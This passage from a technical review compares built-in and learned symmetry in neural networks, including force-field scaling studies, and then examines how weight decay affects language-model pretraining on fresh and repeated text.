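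This is possible because convolutional networks aren't exactly equivariant. Suppose a row of pixels reads 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, and a layer shrinks it by keeping every second value. The result is 1, 1, 1, but if the row shifts by one pixel, the result is 0, 0, 0. This is called aliasing, and it happens when detail too fine for the grid turns into a false coarse pattern. Nonlinear functions such as ReLU also cause aliasing because they create fine detail. One architectural remedy is to blur the signals before shrinking them, but in Gruver and colleagues' comparison this reduced the equivariance error less than larger models, more data or better training recipes did.

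Wilson cites this finding in support of soft preferences. It shows that a network can learn to obey a symmetry about as well as a standard convolutional network does. But none of these networks had exact symmetry, so the finding doesn't show that learned symmetry is better than exact symmetry. The classifiers also differed in training data and augmentation, not just architecture.

Gruver and colleagues compared learned and built-in symmetry more closely on rotated MNIST digits. A pre-trained vision transformer reached an error of 1.14% after further training on the digits, compared with 0.68% to 2.28% for six networks designed for rotation. It beat four of the six, but it had the advantage of pre-training. Learned equivariance was also weaker away from the training data. Both convolutional networks and transformers had larger equivariance errors on test images than on training images, and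 still larger errors on medical images.

Exact equivariance has a more specific advantage when the training data covers only some of the transformations. In small experiments, *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) found that augmentation could reduce the task error of a network without built-in equivariance to that of an equivariant one, although the augmented network's outputs never became exactly equivariant. When the training data covered only some rotations, greater scale eliminated neither the difference in task error nor the remaining equivariance error.

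*Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) compared the approaches on nine image collections, training every network from scratch. On eight of them, a convolutional network equivariant to quarter turns was the most accurate. An invariant version came next, then the ordinary network, and last the ordinary network trained with augmentation (rotated copies of the images). The equivariant network's lead over the ordinary one shrank as the training set grew, as the formula for linear regression would suggest.

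### Symmetry and compute

If built-in symmetry only saves data, someone with plenty of data could do without it. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, using a simulation of rigid objects that fall and collide. A network had to predict the objects' positions at one moment from their shapes and their positions at the previous two. Rotating or shifting the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, rotates or shifts the correct answer in the same way. The researchers compared a standard transformer with one that has this symmetry built in, using training budgets from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations.

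With practically unlimited data, the lowest test loss for a budget of $C$ operations was about

$$L_{\text{standard}} = \frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}}, \qquad L_{\text{equivariant}} = \frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}.$$

The equivariant network's loss was about half the standard network's at every compute budget. By the first formula, the standard network would need about thirteen times as much compute to halve its loss. The fits also imply that, at $10^{18}$ operations, the best standard network has about a million weights and the best equivariant one about 90,000.

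The exponents are too uncertain to show whether this advantage would last at much larger compute budgets. Their central estimates imply that the standard network would catch up at around $10^{27}$ operations, but their confidence intervals overlap.

Inefficient use of hardware could remove much of the advantage sooner. Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, but networks with the same count could differ by up to a factor of ten in training time. The equivariant network used the hardware less efficiently because it performs many small operations. A thirteenfold reduction in operations could therefore bring only a small reduction in training time until someone optimises the code.

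They also fixed the budget at $10^{18}$ operations and varied the amount of distinct training data. Without augmentation, the standard network fell further behind the equivariant network as the data shrank. With random rotations and shifts, it became as data-efficient as the equivariant network if it was trained for thousands of passes over the data. When there was enough data to train in a single pass, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant network still performed better.

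Even the standard network had some hard constraints. Both networks ignored the input order of the scene's parts and forced each object to move as a rigid body. Enforcing rigidity substantially improved performance in early tests.

### Force fields

Chemists use neural networks to predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them, which takes much less computation than a quantum-mechanical calculation. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces with it. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four kinds of network in one pass through up to 34 million molecular structures. They tuned most of the networks at about a million weights and then widened each kind until it filled the memory of one 40-gigabyte processor. The table gives the exponents of the fitted power laws. A larger exponent means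 the loss falls faster.

| Network | Treatment of rotation | Compute | Data | Model size | Fall in loss with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message-passing network | Not built in | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 28% |
| EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 44% |
| eSEN | More detailed geometric quantities | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 60% |

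Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that the advantage of built-in symmetry grows with scale, whereas Brehmer and colleagues found a roughly constant factor. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh saw the same ordering when they measured training time instead of operations, so running more slowly on hardware doesn't cancel the advantage.

The symmetry constraint may account for only part of the difference, because the four networks also differ in the geometric information they process. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh gave eSEN finer geometric quantities, its exponent improved again, although both versions have the same rotational symmetry. Brehmer and colleagues compared two transformers that are more alike, which may be why they found a difference in level but not in slope.

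Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also trained the plain network with a symmetry loss, which adds the network's error on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. The data exponent rose slightly, but the compute exponent stayed at about 0.14. Each training step took six times as much compute, so at equal compute the loss was nearly 30% higher. In a single pass through the data, the compute used on a rotated copy could have been used on a new molecule.

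Rotated copies did help when data was scarce. When the plain network was trained for 100 passes over 1% of the molecules, it overfitted without rotated copies. With them, its loss returned to the power law it had followed on fresh data, but eSEN's loss still fell faster with compute.

These results cover one simple symmetry loss. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) uses another, which trains a transformer's internal features and outputs to change consistently when a molecule rotates. This loss scaled better than ordinary augmentation across several data sets and model sizes.

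A stronger network without built-in symmetry can also change the result of the comparison. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, trained PET, a transformer-based network with 730 million weights and no built-in rotational symmetry, on three large collections of materials. On a benchmark for finding stable materials, PET scored 0.924 on a combined measure of precision and recall, compared with 0.925 for eSEN, the network with the steepest scaling in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's study.

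A smaller PET with 190 million weights, trained on molecules, had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven test sets and lower force errors on five. It needed three times as many passes through the data, but each pass took less compute, and Bigi and colleagues estimate that the total was about the same. So not every network without built-in rotational symmetry scales as poorly as Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's plain network.

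How researchers choose the training data also affects the slopes. In *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?*, Keane, Onwuli and colleagues (2026) trained an invariant network, an equivariant one and PET on 10,000 to 1.16 million atomic structures. Within each architecture, the data exponent varied by a factor of 1.6 to 2 depending on how they selected the structures. The equivariant network usually beat the invariant one, but it did worse with 10,000 structures under two of the selection methods. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's networks all trained on the same data, so sampling can't explain the differences between them, but its effect on the slopes makes their exponents a poor guide to other data sets.

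Low prediction errors may not be enough for chemists, who use these networks to run long simulations. Ananth and Yue (2026) prove in *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials* that a network with tiny average errors in energy and force can still produce a badly wrong simulation. Under some assumptions, this can happen even if the network obeys all the spatial symmetries. Their examples are worst cases, and they consider it an open question whether training without built-in physical constraints is enough at scale.

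### Which symmetries to build in

Bigi and colleagues did not remove every constraint from PET. To decide which symmetries a network can learn, they estimated how many transformed copies of a structure it would need to see, assuming that predictions can change noticeably when an atom moves by 0.1 ångström (a hundred-billionth of a metre). An atom 4 ångströms from the centre can rotate to anywhere on a sphere with an area of about 201 square ångströms. Covering the sphere at that resolution takes

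$$\frac{4\pi \times 4^2}{0.1^2} \approx 20{,}000$$

copies. This is feasible, especially because large data sets already contain similar arrangements of atoms in different orientations. Reflection through a point needs only two copies. Shifts within a repeating cell 10 ångströms wide need about a million, and shifts in open space have no limit. Reordering 30 neighbouring atoms gives $30!$, or about $3 \times 10^{32}$, possibilities. PET therefore learns rotations from data but has shifts and reordering built in, as almost all modern networks for this task do.

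AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, has moved from built-in to learned symmetry. The 2021 version used an equivariant architecture. According to Brehmer and colleagues, the developers of AlphaFold 3 found no benefit from equivariance in 2024 and used augmentation instead. Learned symmetry can also save engineering effort. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, notes that equivariant networks have less standardised training recipes and often need careful tuning, and that developers' time can be scarcer than computing power.

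Some applications are sensitive to small violations of a symmetry. In one crystal form of titanium, the forces on the atoms cancel by symmetry even though the arrangement is unstable in these calculations. When Bigi and colleagues used PET to relax this crystal, PET's slight asymmetry pushed the atoms into a different arrangement. An equivariant network would have left them in place. The new arrangement was physically more stable, but it would mislead someone who wanted to study the original crystal. Across 256,963 relaxed structures, 70% kept their original symmetry under the default tolerance and 88% under a looser one.

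*How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (Domina, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) measured how symmetry develops inside two such transformers during training. It found that building in only the minimum necessary structure made the networks more stable and accurate while keeping them flexible.

Users can also restore much of a symmetry after training by averaging predictions over many rotations. Bigi and colleagues did this for their materials benchmark, but it significantly changed only one of the measures. In long simulations, where averaging at every step would take a lot of computation, they recommend giving the network a different random rotation of the atoms at each step. This prevents systematic errors from building up and requires almost no extra computation.

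## Weight decay in language-model pre-training

Language models learn most of what they know in pre-training, where they predict the next token across a huge body of text. They usually see each text only about once, so they have little chance to overfit, yet developers routinely use weight decay with a coefficient of 0.1. Computing power is growing much faster than the supply of text, so researchers have begun to study training on a small amount of text repeated many times. Models overfit severely in this setting, and the best coefficient is far larger than 0.1.

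### Reading each text once

When every batch is new to the model, the loss on a batch just before the model trains on it is a fair estimate of the loss on new text. The generalisation gap is therefore almost zero, so if weight decay helps, it must also lower the training loss.

Weight decay does help. Chen and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on 100 billion tokens. A tuned amount of decay reduced the validation loss from 2.70 to 2.65 with AdamW, and from 2.62 to 2.51 with Muon. Their cautious decay, which imposes no limit on the weights, reduced it further, to 2.56 with AdamW and 2.42 with Muon. As a control, they applied ordinary decay to a random selection of weights at each step. On average this is the same as weaker ordinary decay, so the loss with AdamW should have been between 2.65 and 2.70. It was 2.82, which is hard to explain and is a reason for some caution about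 the whole comparison.

D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Why do we need weight decay in modern deep learning?*, attribute the benefit of weight decay to how it changes the course of training. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, describes decay in language models as balancing bias against variance. Bias here means the distance training still has to cover, and variance means the noise from estimating gradients on small batches.

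A higher learning rate approaches a minimum faster but leaves more noise in the weights. For a single weight with loss $w^2/2$ and gradient noise of variance 1, a learning rate of 0.1 halves the distance to the minimum about every 7 steps, but the noise keeps the average loss near 0.026. With a rate of 0.01, halving takes 69 steps and the average loss settles near 0.0025. It is therefore better to take large steps first and small ones later. Weight decay contributes to the large early steps by keeping the weight vector short, so that each update changes its direction more. When the learning rate falls at the end of training, the weights fluctuate less.

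If this account is right, a run with weight decay should have a higher loss than a run without it for much of training, but a lower loss by the end. Chen and colleagues saw this with a model of 986 million weights. Without decay, the loss fell faster in mid-training, then levelled off early and finished higher.

### Reducing decay with the learning rate

Ordinary decay also has a side effect late in training. By Chou's formula, the typical squared size of the weights is proportional to $\eta/\lambda$, the learning rate divided by the decay coefficient, so the weights shrink as the learning rate falls. Apte multiplies the coefficient by the current learning rate as a fraction of its peak:

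$$w \leftarrow \left(1 - \lambda\,\frac{\eta^2}{\eta_{\max}}\right)w - \eta\,u.$$

Replacing $\lambda$ by $\lambda\eta/\eta_{\max}$ turns $\eta/\lambda$ into $\eta_{\max}/\lambda$, which stays constant. Defazio had proposed the same rule in 2025 for a different reason. Apte found that Muon's updates tend to push the weights outwards, which makes the weights larger than Chou's formula predicts, but the two rules still produce weights of different sizes. In the largest model, with 932 million weights, the typical weight at the end of training was about 0.029 with ordinary decay and 0.16 with the scaled version.

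After 197 billion tokens, that model had a validation loss of 2.630 with scaled decay and 2.675 with ordinary decay. With scaled decay, it reached 2.675 in 29% fewer steps. The reduction in steps was 22% to 28% in three smaller models. Both rules used a peak coefficient of 0.1, so scaled decay applied less decay in total, and a smaller constant coefficient might have achieved part of the gain.

The scaled coefficient had fallen to a tenth of its peak by the end of these runs, so the final model improved when the pull towards small weights weakened. This is the expected result if decay helps mainly by keeping the early steps effective. A lasting preference for functions with small weights would not explain it.

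### Repeating scarce text

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) examines how low the loss can go when text is limited but computing power is not. The researchers used AdamW to train models on 200 million tokens, repeated over several epochs (passes through the data). With the standard weight decay of 0.1, too many epochs raised the validation loss, and a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the learning rate and number of epochs for each size.

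They then tuned decay as well. Starting from a good guess, they doubled or halved the decay or the number of epochs, or moved the learning rate one notch, and repeated this until no single change lowered the loss. The best settings were:

| Weights | Epochs | Learning rate | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.003 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 16 | 0.003 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 8 | 0.001 | 3.2 |
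| 1.4 billion | 8 | 0.001 | 3.2 |

With these settings, every increase in model size lowered the loss. The estimated limit for an unlimited number of weights is 3.43, compared with about 3.75 for the best model with standard decay. The 1.4-billion-weight model matched what the standard recipe would achieve with about 2.1 times as much text. The steady fall in loss with size agrees with the theory of linear regression, in which a tuned penalty removes double descent.

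Anyone who had kept decay at 0.1 would have concluded that the largest model was too big for the data. Tuning decay once was not enough either. When Kim and colleagues found the best value for the smallest model, 0.8, and used it for all the others, the loss no longer fell steadily with size. (The 1.4-billion-weight model also has fewer layers than the 600-million one, 16 against 24. They noticed this only after most of the experiments, so size isn't the only difference between the two.)

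The result is specific to this setting. Weight decay did not help when an existing model was trained further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text.

A decay of 3.2 is also less extreme than it sounds, because part of the thirtyfold difference from 0.1 compensates for these runs being short. With their batch size, 8 epochs over 200 million tokens take about 6,100 steps. At a learning rate that peaks at 0.001 and falls to zero, a decay of 0.1 shrinks a weight that receives no gradient updates by only about a quarter over the whole run, while a decay of 3.2 shrinks it to less than a ten-thousandth of its initial size. Apte's longest run had about 376,000 steps and a higher learning rate, so even 0.1 was enough to shrink the initial weights to almost nothing.

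### When stronger decay pays

Tuning alone doesn't separate the cost of strong decay from its benefit. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, tried to do so by fitting a formula to hundreds of runs, with models of up to a billion weights and up to 16 epochs. In its simplest form, the predicted loss is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(UR)^{\beta}} + P\,(R-1)\,\frac{N}{U},$$

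where $N$ is the number of weights, $U$ the number of distinct tokens and $R$ the number of epochs. The first three terms describe training on fresh text: a floor $E$, the cost of a small model and the cost of little training. The last is the cost of overfitting. It is zero for a single epoch and grows with repetition and with the size of the model relative to its data.

They fitted the formula separately for four strengths of weight decay. The last column shows the calculated penalty from overfitting for a model with 250 million weights trained for 8 passes over 100 million tokens.

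| Weight decay | Floor $E$ | Coefficient $P$ | Cost of overfitting (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.84 | 0.0231 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.91 | 0.0129 | 0.23 |
| 1.0 | 2.05 | 0.0071 | 0.12 |
| 3.0 | 2.79 | 0.0008 | 0.01 |

Increasing weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cuts the overfitting coefficient by about 70% but raises the loss when no text is repeated. The better value depends on the compute budget. For 250 million distinct tokens, a fuller version of the formula predicts a lower loss with 0.1 up to about $3.2\times10^{18}$ operations, and with 1.0 beyond that.

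Lovelace and colleagues tested the prediction by training a model in each setting with the size and number of epochs that the formula recommended. They report perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is effectively choosing among.

| Operations | Perplexity, decay 0.1 | Perplexity, decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| $3\times10^{18}$ | 23.38 | 22.93 |
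| $5\times10^{18}$ | 22.91 | 21.66 |
| $1\times10^{19}$ | 23.13 | 20.34 |

Strong decay was slightly ahead at $3\times10^{18}$ operations, so the crossover comes a little earlier than predicted. Beyond the crossover, more computation barely improved results with standard decay. With 500 million tokens, a decay of 0.1 was still slightly better at $10^{19}$ operations (18.52 against 18.75) but worse by $3\times10^{19}$ (18.16 against 16.63).

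Lovelace and colleagues interpret the higher floor as a sign that strong decay reduces the model's effective capacity. That is possible, but there are two other plausible explanations. Lovelace and colleagues used the same learning rate for every strength of decay, whereas Kim and colleagues found that stronger decay works best with a higher learning rate, so some of the extra loss may come from poor tuning. The floor would also rise if decay were only a soft preference, because the training loss is averaged over tokens, so decay does not weaken relative to it as the amount of text grows. $E$ is also an extrapolation to a model of unlimited size trained on unlimited text, far beyond the runs used to fit it.

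### Hiding part of the text

Some language models learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one. These are called masked diffusion models, and several studies had found that they cope better with repeated text than ordinary models do. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that weak decay explains most of this advantage. With 257 million weights, 100 million tokens and a decay of 0.1, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. Strong decay lowered these to 3.48 and 3.42. (A diffusion model's figure is only an upper bound on its loss, so the small reversal means little.)

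Xu and colleagues then asked whether masking adds anything once decay is strong. They trained ordinary models on two copies of each text, one intact and one in which a special mask token replaces a random share of the tokens:

$$L_{\text{next token}}(\text{intact text}) + c\,L_{\text{next token}}(\text{masked text}).$$

Masking is data augmentation for text, so it doesn't restrict the functions the model can represent. Unlike mirrored letters, masked copies don't contradict the originals, because the mask token distinguishes them. A sufficiently flexible model could handle masked text separately and keep its predictions on intact text unchanged. If masking improves those predictions, it is because both tasks use the same weights.

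Masking lowered the loss slightly in all five matched runs at each of five model sizes, by about 0.006 for the model with 72 million weights and 0.03 for the one with 1.4 billion (from 3.347 to 3.317). It also helped on computer code, with settings tuned only on ordinary text. Xu and colleagues estimate that, for 200 to 400 million tokens, masking helps as much as training on about 1.3 times as much text. It requires extra computation because the model processes each text twice.

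Their most striking test result was a rise in accuracy from 45% to 55% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. This is less impressive than it looks, because guessing would give 50%.

The gain was spread unevenly over many tokens. Masking lowered the loss by at least 1 nat on 6.6% of tokens and raised it by at least 1 nat on 5.4%. The largest improvements came after unusual text, such as rare names or mixed scripts, where a model that relies on exact memories of its training text is likely to predict poorly.

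### A rule for choosing decay

In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) criticise Lovelace and colleagues for keeping decay fixed within each set of runs. For 100 million tokens, the resulting formula predicts that the best achievable loss is lowest at around $10^{18}$ operations and rises with more computation. Baron and colleagues argue that the predicted rise occurs partly because the larger runs had too little decay.

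They searched for the best learning rate and decay at 110 combinations of model size, data and epochs, using Muon. Their fitted rule for decay is

$$\lambda = 108\;\frac{N^{0.398}\,R^{0.660}}{U^{0.870}}.$$

Under the rule that Baron and colleagues fitted, doubling the number of weights raises the best decay by 32%, doubling the epochs raises it by 58%, and doubling the text lowers it by 45%. For 398 million weights, 100 million tokens and 32 epochs, the rule gives about 0.31. This is not comparable with Kim and colleagues' 3.2, because the same coefficient has different effects in Muon and AdamW. When fitted only to runs with at most a sixteenth of a target run's computation, the rule predicted nearly the best settings for that run. Several older rules did clearly worse. They ignore how often the text is repeated, and some lower the decay as models grow.

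The best weight decay falls when extra training steps come from new text, but rises when they come from repeated text. If decay only had to compensate for short runs, it should fall in both cases.

Under the companion rule for the learning rate, doubling the epochs lowers the best rate by about 31%. Combined with the rule for weight decay, this raises the product $\eta\lambda$ by only 9% and cuts the ratio $\eta/\lambda$ by more than half. The product sets how fast a matrix turns once its size has settled, and the ratio sets that size. With repeated data, the best settings therefore seem to shrink the weights much more than they speed up the turning. If decay worked only through the turning rate, as Wen and colleagues propose for training on fresh text, the product alone should matter. Both rules were fitted to a single architecture, however, and some of its parameters, such as the tables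 that convert tokens into vectors, may respond differently from the rest.

At the largest budgets, the loss of a single model trained with the new decay rule still eventually began to rise, perhaps because the rule had to extrapolate too far. Baron and colleagues avoided this by ensembling: training several models independently and averaging their outputs. Ensembling with the new rule reached a loss below 3.20 at $10^{20}$ operations, whereas the earlier recipe never got below 3.35.

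Ensembling also changes how much weight decay is best. Kim and colleagues found that a large ensemble generally does best when each member has half the decay and twice the epochs that suit a single model. Each member then overfits more, but the members make partly different mistakes, and averaging cancels some of them. Functions too overfitted to use alone can therefore be useful in an ensemble. This is easier to explain if decay adjusts the balance between fitting the training data and keeping the weights small than if it excludes bad functions.

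### Does the limit on the weights matter?

Raising the weight decay $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 3.2 lowers AdamW's approximate limit on the size of each weight, $1/\lambda$, from 10 to about 0.31, so strong decay might work by excluding some functions. This could explain its effect only if some weights are at or near the limit and training would otherwise produce the functions that the limit excludes.

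Kim and colleagues chose their settings by validation loss, which doesn't measure how close any weight came to the limit of 0.31. Chou's formula gives a rough estimate. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 3.2, random updates of size 1 produce a typical weight of about 0.013, or 0.05 with the correction for momentum, which is still only a sixth of the limit. The margin narrows as decay increases, because the limit shrinks in proportion to $1/\lambda$ and the typical weight only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$. Weights whose gradients keep pointing the same way could still reach the limit. The gains in normalisation layers could too, because they usually start at 1, although many training recipes exempt them from decay.

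Apte's measurements allow a firmer answer for Muon at a decay of 0.1, where a matrix with entries of average size is well inside the limit on its spectral norm. Apte proves that this limit can keep training from reaching the best solution, and notes that norms above $1/\lambda$ do occur in transformers. But Apte's experiments used the version of Muon with enlarged updates, which raises the limit to 64 for a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix. If the typical entry is 0.029, as at the end of the largest run with ordinary decay, the square root of the sum of the squared entries is about 30, and the spectral norm can't be larger than that.

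Even if some weights did reach 0.31, the limit might barely restrict what the model can represent. Normalisation layers cancel the scale of many matrices, so a limit is more likely to matter in the output layer. In the 1.4-billion-weight model, each token's score is a weighted sum of 2,048 signals. If these have a typical size of 1 and every weight is at most 0.31, a score can reach about 640. A score only 10 higher than another token's is enough to make the model nearly certain to choose the first over the second. The limit therefore easily allows confident predictions, although it may exclude other functions that are harder to identify.

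The evidence from repeated text fits a soft preference better than a hard limit, but tuning studies can't settle the matter. Changing the decay coefficient changes the limit, the typical size of the weights and how fast they change direction, and any of these could lower validation loss. Recording how many weights lie close to the limit during training would help. A more direct test would keep decay at 0.1 and clip every weight at 0.31, which imposes the same limit as a decay of 3.2 without the stronger pull. If this gave most of the benefit of the higher decay, the limit would be responsible. Training on repeated text with strong cautious decay would test the preference separately, because cautious decay favours small weights without limiting them.
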